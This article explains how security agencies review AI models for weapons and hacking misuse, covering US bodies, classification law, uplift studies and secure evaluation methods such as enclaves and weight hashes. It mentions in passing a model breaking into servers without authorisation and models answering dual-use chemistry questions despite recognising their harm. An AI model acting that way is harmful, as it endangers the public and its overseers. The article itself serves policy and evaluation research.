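# Classified Review of AI Misuse Risk by National Security Agencies

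## What a classified review of an AI model is and who carries it out

A classified review of an AI model is an assessment whose questions, methods or results a government keeps wholly or partly secret under its classification rules. Its usual purpose is to find out whether a person could use the model to help build a weapon or break into computer networks. Security agencies, which are government bodies responsible for defence, intelligence or weapons security, do much of this work. American nuclear weapons officials have tested AI models in this way since 2024. In June 2026 President Donald Trump made the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding when a model is skilled enough at hacking to need extra scrutiny. The NSA is the signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency within the defence department.

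Car safety testing in the United States is more open. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is a safety regulator, a civilian body that judges whether a product is safe enough and normally explains its decisions in public. It crashes cars carrying dummies into walls. Government researchers then analyse the measurements, share them with the public and set national standards, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story in Spanish. By contrast, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, used a top secret environment when it began testing Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic planned to share its findings with scientific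 laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests, but it did not disclose them to the public.

### What the reviewers look for

Classified reviews deal mainly with misuse risk, which is the risk that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, distinguishes misuse from malfunctions, in which a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways, and from systemic risks such as mass job loss. A review of misuse does not assess these other risks. For example, a finding that a model gives a would-be bomb-maker little help does not show whether the same model, acting without authorisation, might break into a company's servers.

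Reviewers want to know a model's uplift, which is how much it improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools already available. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* defines uplift more loosely, as help beyond what the person already knows. The two definitions can give different results. For example, a model that repeats a textbook teaches a novice a lot, but does little to improve their chance of success if the textbook is in the library.

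DualChem, the 600-question chemistry test that FedScoop described, also shows how indirect the usual measurements are. The company Scale AI built it with the US government's AI testing centre and ran about 30 advanced models on it. The models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Even when a model recognised that a question had both harmless and harmful uses, it usually answered. These scores are evidence of what a model knows, but to measure uplift, testers would have to compare people working with the model against people working without it.

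A poor score is ambiguous too, since the model may be weak or the testers may have questioned it badly. Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability, for instance by rephrasing requests, supplying tools or turning off refusals. Turning off refusals also lets testers assess the model's ability separately from its safeguards, the measures that stop or detect misuse. Safeguards include refusals, monitoring, access limits, and classifiers, which are programs that label a conversation as concerning or harmless. A developer may then use the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

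### Levels of secrecy

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that it can trust a person with classified information up to a given level. A cleared reviewer has a clearance and may see the classified material that an assessment needs. President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the levels for most subjects. Officials mark information Top Secret if they could reasonably expect a leak to cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Confidential if they could expect simply damage. In each case they must be able to identify or describe the damage.

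The order allows officials to classify information on subjects that include weapons of mass destruction and the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security. They may also classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if it reveals a further connection between them. Because language models are good at combining scattered facts, a tester could have grounds to classify a model's answer even if every sentence in it is already in print. To be classified, information must belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. Officials may not classify anything to hide an error, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition, and they must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

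Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate, older regime. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists' site, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor were the only American statutes up to that time to set up a programme for restricting information. They created a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy, unless officials have declassified it or removed it from the category. The encyclopaedia article *Restricted Data* records one interpretation under which such information is "born classified", meaning secret from the start even if no government agency helped create it. If that is right, a commercial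 model could in principle generate Restricted Data on a company's own servers, and a company without cleared staff would have trouble checking whether it had.

Some unclassified material is still controlled, meaning that laws or government policies require officials to protect it. A developer's trade secrets are a typical example. The word "confidential" also doesn't always refer to the classification level of that name. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* described the government's new testing framework as confidential, which plainly meant that the White House had not published it.

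People with a clearance can see information at that level only if they need it for their work, a condition known as need-to-know. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code applies this condition to Restricted Data. Defense Department personnel can receive such data only if the head of their agency, or a designated official, certifies that their duties require it and determines that their access will not endanger the country's security. An engineer at an AI company could hold a Top Secret clearance and still not be entitled to see the NSA's test questions.

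Only the government can lower a classification, too. Under the 2009 White House order, the official who classified the information can do so if still in the same post, as can that official's successor or supervisors, among others. Restricted Data is harder to release. When it relates mainly to the military use of atomic weapons, the energy authorities and the Defense Department must agree that publication is safe, and the President decides if they cannot agree. People with authorised access may challenge a classification they think improper. A developer can ask for a version that its whole staff may read, but it cannot declassify the findings about its own model.

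### The bodies involved

The civilian side of the American system is in the Commerce Department, whose AI testing centre opened as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes the order. The centre, still best known as CAISI, chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced as a way to pool expertise across agencies. Britain's AI Security Institute is CAISI's closest foreign counterpart.

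| Body | Mandate | Weapons field | Legal power over release | Normal publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA | Nuclear weapons and nuclear security | Nuclear and radiological | None over AI models | Testing announced; detailed findings withheld |
| NSA | Signals intelligence and cybersecurity | Hacking | Applies the "covered frontier model" label; no power to license | Classified benchmark; general security advice public |
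| CAISI | Testing and measurement of advanced AI | Cyber, chemical and biological | None; works by agreement with developers | Public reports until a reported halt in June 2026 |
| TRAINS Taskforce | Joint testing and research across agencies | All of the above, plus conventional military capabilities | None | Purpose and founding members public |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing and research for the British government | Cyber, chemical and biological | None | Research and selected test results public |

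None of the five is a safety regulator like the highway agency. CAISI came closest in practice because it published evaluations, including several of Chinese models. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings. His letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026) praised the NSA's expertise and asked that CAISI's research remain public as far as possible. Publication has not stopped entirely, since DualChem came out in October. That month the NSA (2026) also joined CAISI and other agencies to issue advice on preparing for AI incidents.

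The civilian side is also small. América TeVé put CAISI's funding at 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over who should evaluate models even before the June order, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model* (2026). Britain has handled at least one model differently. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, through the civilian AI Security Institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

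### Testing, setting the threshold and deciding on release

Public debate about government "vetting" of AI tends to treat three jobs as one, though different people can do them. Testing means giving a model questions and tasks and recording what it can do. Setting the threshold means choosing the level of ability at which a model gets special treatment. Making the release decision means deciding whether and when customers may use the model.

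By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations of AI models, including some that their developers had not yet released, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. It worked under agreements with developers, starting with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and officials were not blocking releases, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported.

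Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), three departments build a classified benchmark for hacking ability, and the NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers cannot refuse the label, but they can choose whether to hand over such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). His objection to the label is fair, though the order does not ban models that receive it.

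The developer still formally decides whether to release a model. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued before the order appeared that the administration lacked the authority to make vetting mandatory, and the order's text rules out any licensing or preclearance requirement. But the government has influenced releases in other ways. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it did not release the model broadly until July. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy organisation highly critical of Trump, calls the result a de facto licensing system. That fairly describes the pressure on companies, but it has little bearing on classified testing. The White House finished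 its voluntary framework only around the start of August, so neither step can have resulted from the framework's procedures. The administration has since lifted the controls that affected Mythos, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

The same article reports that the NSA also wants to use these models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency sought access to all of them. "Access" can mean the service an ordinary customer gets, a copy inside a government system or a security test, so news that the NSA has a model does not prove that the agency has reviewed it.

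Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in Congress on 10 November 2026. The bill would for the first time give a tester's advice something close to veto power over a model's deployment. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would have to submit covered models to the NSA, which would have 30 days to evaluate them and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, unless the government missed its deadline. The Commerce Department would write the regulations.

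### Timeline

The most recent event is a joint statement by the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* summarises the statement.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | The NNSA begins testing Claude 3 Sonnet | Axios |
| August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI sign agreements with the US AI Safety Institute | PYMNTS |
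| 20 November 2024 | The institute announces the TRAINS Taskforce | NIST |
| June 2025 | The institute becomes CAISI | NIST |
| May 2026 | More companies agree to share models with CAISI | PYMNTS |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | White House |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department puts export controls on two Anthropic models | Center for American Progress |
| By early August 2026 | The White House completes its testing framework and leaves it unpublished | CBS News |
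| 10 November 2026 | Two members of Congress introduce a bill for mandatory NSA review | MeriTalk |
| 2 December 2026 | Three agencies issue a statement on AI and cryptography | The Paypers |

In the December statement, the agencies confirmed that American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies and the companies had together concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. They were well placed to judge this, but the agencies did not name the affected systems, so the public had almost no way to check the conclusion.

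The same two questions arise at every stage of a classified review, from the decision to hold one to the use of its result. The first is whether cleared reviewers have the expertise to ask things, or recognise dangerous answers, that outside specialists could not. The second is how much secrecy limits outside criticism and makes the findings harder to use, since the engineers who design the safeguards and write the safety case may have to rely on a finding without seeing the reasons for it.

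## Deciding which weapons risks need reviewers with security clearances

Clearing reviewers takes time and keeps their reasoning from outsiders, so a government has good reason to insist on it only where it would change the result. That depends on the weapon. A chemist can check a model's answer against published experiments, but an outside physicist has no such way to check a warhead design. Four questions help to tell the cases apart:

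1. Is the knowledge needed to grade the model's answers secret? If so, only cleared reviewers can mark them.
2. Is the knowledge of who would misuse the model secret? If so, intelligence analysts should help choose the scenarios, though other people may still be able to do the marking.
3. Would the test questions themselves reveal something? If so, testers must restrict who sees them, whoever marks the answers.
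4. Could an uncleared expert reach the same verdict from public material? If so, an open assessment can come first, with a classified one as an extra check.

The last question matters because classified information can exist without changing a review's conclusion. Uncleared testers can sometimes rule out a danger even in fields where they could never confirm it. For example, if a model fails at university physics even under skilled questioning, they can conclude that it would be little use to a bomb designer. A high mark, however, would not show that the model could design a weapon.

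Knowledge of likely attackers is partly secret in every field. On the other three questions the fields differ:

| Field | Does grading need secret knowledge? | Would the questions reveal something? | Could an uncleared expert reach the same verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes, for weapon design | Yes | Only on a weak model, or on steps such as smuggling |
| Radiological | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually |
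| Chemical | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually |
| Biological | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually, with laboratory trials |
| Cyber | Rarely | Yes, if they use unrepaired flaws or real defences | Yes on the model's skill, no on the danger to secret systems |

### Nuclear weapons

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for monitoring dangerous abilities in its models, gives the clearest public statement of why nuclear risk is different. OpenAI measures its "tracked" categories, such as biological and chemical weapons and hacking, each time it prepares a major release. To be tracked, a risk must meet five criteria, including that tests can closely follow its potential for harm. Nuclear and radiological weapons are only a "research" category, in which OpenAI is still working out how an attack might happen and how to test for the relevant abilities.

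OpenAI explains that basic information about nuclear weapons design is public, but the knowledge needed to make a working weapon is extensive and classified. A bomb-maker would also need specialised equipment and fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The company concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". This reasoning combines two arguments. The physical obstacles make an attack less likely, but only the secrecy is a reason to bring in cleared reviewers, because it makes it harder to measure how much a model would help.

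OpenAI expects nuclear attacks to be much more severe than radiological ones, yet it leaves both out of its routine measurements of model ability. It does train its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons, and it tests whether they refuse, but those tests don't measure whether a model's answer would have been correct.

This remains OpenAI's position in its more recent documents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, about a model with strong hacking abilities, still linked to the 2025 announcement that listed nuclear and radiological risk as a research category. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, repeats the sentence about classified work almost word for word. It also sorts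 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks into three tiers, but the descriptions of the upper two are about chemical and biological threats, so a model could become much better at nuclear weapons design without clearly reaching a higher tier.

An uncleared tester cannot reliably judge a model's answer about a step in building a bomb that the open literature does not cover. The tester can check the arithmetic and compare the physics with textbooks, but several answers may fit everything in print when only one would work. Asking more outside physicists won't help much, because they have read the same books, and the tester cannot build a bomb to find out which answer works. The tester may therefore raise the alarm over a worthless answer, or dismiss a correct one because it contradicts an error in the published literature.

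A developer cannot solve this by writing its own answer key, because the key would amount to a list of secrets. Hiring a retired weapons designer would not help, because Restricted Data stays secret until officials declassify it. Even answers that the developer's physicists worked out from scratch might be "born classified", meaning classified from the moment they are created. A developer could employ cleared staff in a government-approved facility, but officials would then control who could read the key.

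Marking a model's answers can reveal classified information. Under an earlier version of its framework, OpenAI asked nine radiological and nuclear specialists to question a version of its o1 model without safety refusals. A senior member of the company's national security team found the specialists, and OpenAI screened them for government and industry experience. Specialists like these can catch elementary mistakes, but if one of them recognised a classified fact in an answer and marked it correct, the mark would confirm the fact to everyone who saw it. Anthropic faced a similar limit when it worked with the NNSA, which had to keep certain information classified while Anthropic protected its users' data.

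### Radiological and chemical weapons

A radiological weapon harms people through radiation or contamination, without a nuclear explosion. OpenAI puts it in the same category as nuclear weapons, but it is much easier to assess without classified information, since universities, hospitals and reactor operators teach people about radiation and how to handle its sources.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that reviewers without security clearances can assess these risks. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The researchers, from Amazon and its partner Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science to write attack plans. Some used an unreleased model from the start, and others had only public tools such as internet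 search. One group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which involved the model.

The researchers counted uplift as material only if the rise in a score was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only radiological plans met this standard. The specialists also estimated the chance that each plan made with the model would end in the delivery of a weapon. The lowest average in each field was 23% for radiological plans and between 7% and 11% for the rest.

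Gupta and colleagues chose graders for their doctoral training or long experience and did not require a security clearance. The study's clearest warning therefore did not depend on access to secrets, and it was in a field that OpenAI does not routinely track. Amazon's team then changed the model's training and content filters, and the model no longer crossed the thresholds when they repeated the test. The evidence is limited because nobody carried out the plans and the grades are predictions. Research that needs no clearance can still leave out details, and this study does not name the model.

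The nuclear part of the same study shows a limit of this approach. Participants planned how to obtain nuclear material, transport it and smuggle it across a border, and the graders found no meaningful uplift. That result is useful evidence about smuggling, but not about whether the model could help design a weapon, because the exercise didn't cover design.

Chemistry resembles the radiological case. The graders found no improvement in the technical quality of chemical plans, though the model helped people revise the practical side of an attack, such as avoiding the police. Scale AI's DualChem benchmark also shows that an outside company can mark difficult chemistry questions. The questions may still need protection, because an attacker could learn from a detailed list which steps specialists consider hard, but testers can keep the list private without classifying it. Cleared reviewers would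 be more useful if a model's answer involved unpublished work from a state weapons programme, because outside chemists would have nothing to compare it with.

### Biological weapons

The best public evidence on biology comes from a randomised laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but no language models. The rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

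The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models, though even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

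The researchers then pooled the results and estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical assumptions are right. Access could therefore have slightly reduced people's chance of success or more than doubled it, although the researchers estimated an 85% or so probability that it helped.

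The 5.2% and 6.6% completion rates don't prove that models don't help. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and they warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, they gave participants an equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, which an attacker would have to find.

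The trial did not need classified information because its results could be checked in the laboratory. Instruments counted living cells, and genetic sequencing showed whether participants had assembled DNA correctly. People testing for nuclear risks have no equivalent way to check answers. The researchers asked a board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security to weigh the risks of publication, and the board approved it. Officials worried about a biological study can ask for that kind of advice without making the whole study secret.

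### Hacking

Hacking is the easiest of the five fields to evaluate without classified review, since a tester can usually see whether a model has broken into a test system. OpenAI concluded from its own evaluations that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, which means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Companies have an interest in judging their own products favourably, but this conclusion required OpenAI to add safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute has also published results from hacking tests.

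The case for keeping the questions secret is stronger. If a test used a flaw that nobody had repaired, anyone who read the test could exploit it. A realistic copy of a military network would reveal the network's defences. And an uncleared expert who could measure a model's skill might still not know how much damage it could do to systems whose details are classified. The difficulty of grading is therefore a weak justification for the NSA's classified benchmark, and the agency has to rely on the sensitivity of its questions and on what it knows about attackers and their targets.

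### What published tests measure

Many published tests cover knowledge, which is cheaper to measure than uplift. The Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, two biology benchmarks, consist of factual questions and short computer tasks. Hong and colleagues note that these tests omit manual skill and how people use models in practice. Novices, unlike experts, may be unable to ask precise questions or notice bad answers. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models frequently suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

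Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap. Specialists rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 69% of the chemical plans made with it, yet those plans did not show material uplift. Good instructions don't necessarily produce a better plan than a person could make with a search engine.

Other tests measure whether a model will help at all. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, wrote 200 prompts, with 50 for each type of weapon, and raters classed the answers of ten models as safe or unsafe. Raters don't need secret knowledge for this because they don't have to decide whether the information is correct, but this also means that an "unsafe" answer about a nuclear weapon may be nonsense.

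| Test | Field | What it measures | What it cannot measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench | Biological | Knowledge and short tasks | Manual skill, or use by novices |
| DualChem | Chemical | Knowledge | Uplift over existing tools |
| Prompts by Kumar and colleagues | All except cyber | Willingness to give unsafe answers | Whether the answers are correct |
| Planning study by Gupta and colleagues | All except cyber | Quality of plans with and without a model | Whether the plans would work |
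| Trial by Hong and colleagues | Biological | Success at laboratory tasks | Ability to obtain materials and complete a whole project |

None of these tests checks a model's advice on designing a working nuclear weapon. A larger public benchmark would not check it either, because writing one would require the same secret answers.

### What intelligence about attackers could add

Uplift depends on who is using the model. Help with a laboratory technique matters much more to a group that lacks only a trained biologist than to one that already has one. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to obtain a weapon, what they already have and where they are stuck. Testers could use that knowledge to choose more realistic participants, budgets and tasks.

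Without classified intelligence, researchers have to make assumptions. Gupta and colleagues based their imaginary attackers on real types of offender, and gave the chemical, biological and radiological attacker $7,500 and the nuclear smuggler $75,000. These figures may be sensible, but an agency with informants or intercepted messages could check whether they match current plots. It could also check whether would-be attackers usually fail at the laboratory work that Hong and colleagues tested or earlier, when they try to buy materials.

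Gupta and colleagues set some of their thresholds according to how often known attempts at attacks had succeeded. If police and intelligence services have secretly stopped other plots, the public record makes success look more common than it is. The thresholds would then be too high, and a dangerous model could pass. Cleared analysts could correct the success rate and might be able to share it with researchers without describing the plots.

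Not all closed information is classified, however. Gupta and colleagues cite a non-public University of Maryland database of radiological and nuclear material outside official control. Researchers may be able to access some sources like this without a clearance. Intelligence also mainly covers people whom agencies have already noticed. If AI makes weapons work possible for a new kind of attacker, past cases may be a poor guide, so testers still need to test for attackers and scenarios that no agency has suggested.

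### Objections to relying on cleared experts

Weapons experts don't necessarily know how to test language models. A physicist may blame the model for a vague reply to a poorly worded question. OpenAI treats the result of any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also accepts that the specialists it consults "may not necessarily be AI experts" and treats their opinions as only one part of the evidence.

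There is also little sign that people learn the skill quickly. Hong and colleagues gave all their participants four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, and heavier users did no better at growing cells.

Uncleared AI engineers and cleared weapons specialists can divide the work. The engineers develop prompts and tools on unclassified questions of similar difficulty, then pass them to the specialists, who ask the secret questions and mark the answers. This is better than either group working alone, but the unclassified questions may not be similar enough to the secret ones, and the engineers cannot read the failed answers to see what went wrong. An agency would do better still with a few cleared people who understood both AI and weapons, if it could recruit them.

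Another objection is that much basic nuclear science is decades old and public. An uncleared physicist can grade any answer already in print, and such an answer may provide little uplift. OpenAI concedes that basic design information is public. But public accounts can be mistaken or incomplete, and a model that reliably picked out the correct parts could help a bomb-maker even without access to secret documents. To test for this ability, a grader has to know which parts are correct.

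Even so, the objection rules out cleared review for much of the testing of nuclear risks from AI. Outside specialists can grade answers on textbook physics, check refusals and judge most smuggling plans. If fissile material is the main obstacle, better design advice would make little difference to most would-be attackers. It would matter most to a group that already had the material, and an intelligence agency is much more likely than an AI company to know whether such a group exists.

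## Giving government reviewers access to an unreleased model

Cleared reviewers can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access, and the kind of access limits what they can learn. If they receive an early version, or one that still refuses most of their questions, they may find little danger in a model that later proves dangerous.

### The agreement

American developers have voluntarily given the government this access since 2024. On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* from NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency and CAISI's parent body. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart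 to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda.

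NIST did not list the models or give results for the more than 40 evaluations that CAISI had completed by then. Press coverage described all of these as pre-deployment tests, but NIST's wording may also cover assessments after release. It is unclear how many were classified. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the three companies' models would go through classified testing, but NIST wrote only that the agreements support such testing.

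The announcements outline the agreements without giving their full text:

| Subject | What the announcements disclose | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Access | CAISI can test before and after release | Which versions it receives, and how long before release |
| Safeguards | Developers frequently reduce or remove them for testing | Which safeguards, and whether a developer may refuse |
| Place | Classified testing is possible | Who holds the model during a test |
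| Testers | Evaluators from across government may take part | Which agencies have tested which models |
| Results | Developers receive feedback | Who else may see the results, and what CAISI may publish |

The White House's testing framework may settle some of these points, but CBS News reported that it was still unpublished in September. By November, CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This made the question of who else may see the results more pressing.

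On 11 May, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's announcement of the new agreements had disappeared from its site. The link later led to CAISI's pages, and NIST has its own copy online, so the removal may have been routine.

Microsoft gave more detail about its own agreement in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026). The company will work with NIST on shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately look for misuse and unexpected behaviour. This should improve the methods. But a developer that helps write a test knows what is in it, so a classified review needs separate questions.

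A government could instead require access by law, as the bill introduced in November 2026 would. Voluntary agreements are quicker to set up and change, and a company may be more open about a weakness when the reviewers cannot block its product. But under a voluntary agreement the company decides when to hand over the model, and the arrangement is failing if customers regularly get new models before reviewers do.

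One government's access can also depend on another's. Britain's AI Security Institute has voluntary agreements for testing models before deployment, but the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In September the institute disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The British AI minister has since confirmed that the institute is testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all.

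### The version to test

A developer produces many versions of a model before release. Testing an early version gives the developer time to act on the findings, but further training may make the model more capable. Testing the version intended for release gives more relevant results but leaves less time to fix problems. Reviewers can look for warning signs in the early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one.

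They also need to record the finished product's instructions and tools, and how much computing power the developer lets it use on each answer, as well as the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training that determine its answers). A model that fails a hacking task in a bare test system may succeed once customers connect it to better software.

A developer can help reviewers check that the released model has the same weights as the one they tested by giving them a hash of the weights at the test and again at release. A hash is a short string that changes if even one weight changes. If the two hashes match, the weights are almost certainly identical. If they differ, reviewers know to ask why, but they can't tell from the hash whether the developer made a trivial correction or trained the model for another month.

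Reviewers who can only send questions to the developer's system must also take the developer's word that the hash belongs to the model answering them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an emerging technique called fingerprinting, which may detect significant changes to the weights without direct access to them, though its limits need more study. NIST's announcements mention neither hashing nor fingerprinting. If the released model scores much higher on public tests than the reviewed version did, the classified finding may apply to a weaker model than the one people are using.

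### The place to run the test

The reviewing agency doesn't want the developer to see its test questions, because they could reveal unpatched software flaws and would let the developer train the model to pass. The developer is also reluctant to hand over the model's weights, because anyone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Double Blind Evals* that they knew of no outside tester that had received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights so that it could keep its benchmark secret.

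One solution is to move the model into a government facility, as Anthropic and the NNSA did when they deployed Claude in a Top Secret environment. Cleared reviewers can then ask secret questions, read the answers and change their approach as they go. But the developer has to trust the government to protect the weights. Its uncleared engineers also can't see the test, so if the model gives poor answers because someone set it up badly, they can't check the records to find the fault.

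The other obvious choice is to send the questions to the developer's own system. This is cheap, and the developer's engineers know the hardware and can fix problems quickly. But the developer can read the questions. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), contracts and promises not to keep logs have long protected outside testers' prompts. Trask and colleagues warn that questions could still accidentally leak into training data. For classified questions, a promise isn't enough, because uncleared employees aren't allowed to receive them.

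When only the marking requires classified knowledge, reviewers can send unclassified questions to the developer's system and mark the answers in a secure facility. This is riskier for nuclear weapons design, because an answer might itself count as Restricted Data and would already be on the company's servers.

### Computing in a protected enclave

A third method uses an enclave, a protected part of a computer chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates at the start and destroys at the end, so even the computer's owner cannot read the contents. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this kind of shared computing. They will study ways to evaluate AI when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) gives national security as one possible reason for this.

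Trask and colleagues describe how a test works when neither side shows the other its secrets:

1. One side starts an enclave, usually on a rented cloud computer, with software that both sides trust.
2. The chip produces a signed hash of that software. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects, a process called attestation.
3. The developer sends in its weights and the code that runs the model. The tester sends in its questions and the code that analyses the answers. Either side can black out parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
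4. Both sides read the visible code and approve the test.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side the two have agreed on. The operator then shuts it down.

Attestation also helps with version control, because a developer cannot replace the agreed software undetected. It does not cover the weights, which the developer sends in afterwards, so reviewers would still want a hash of those.

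OpenMined tried an early form of this method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the British institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret model, and five rows from a biology dataset in place of secret data. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on the same call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest preparing and approving the test.

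The first pilot in which both sides had real secrets to protect followed in 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with prompts that no model had processed before, taken from a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

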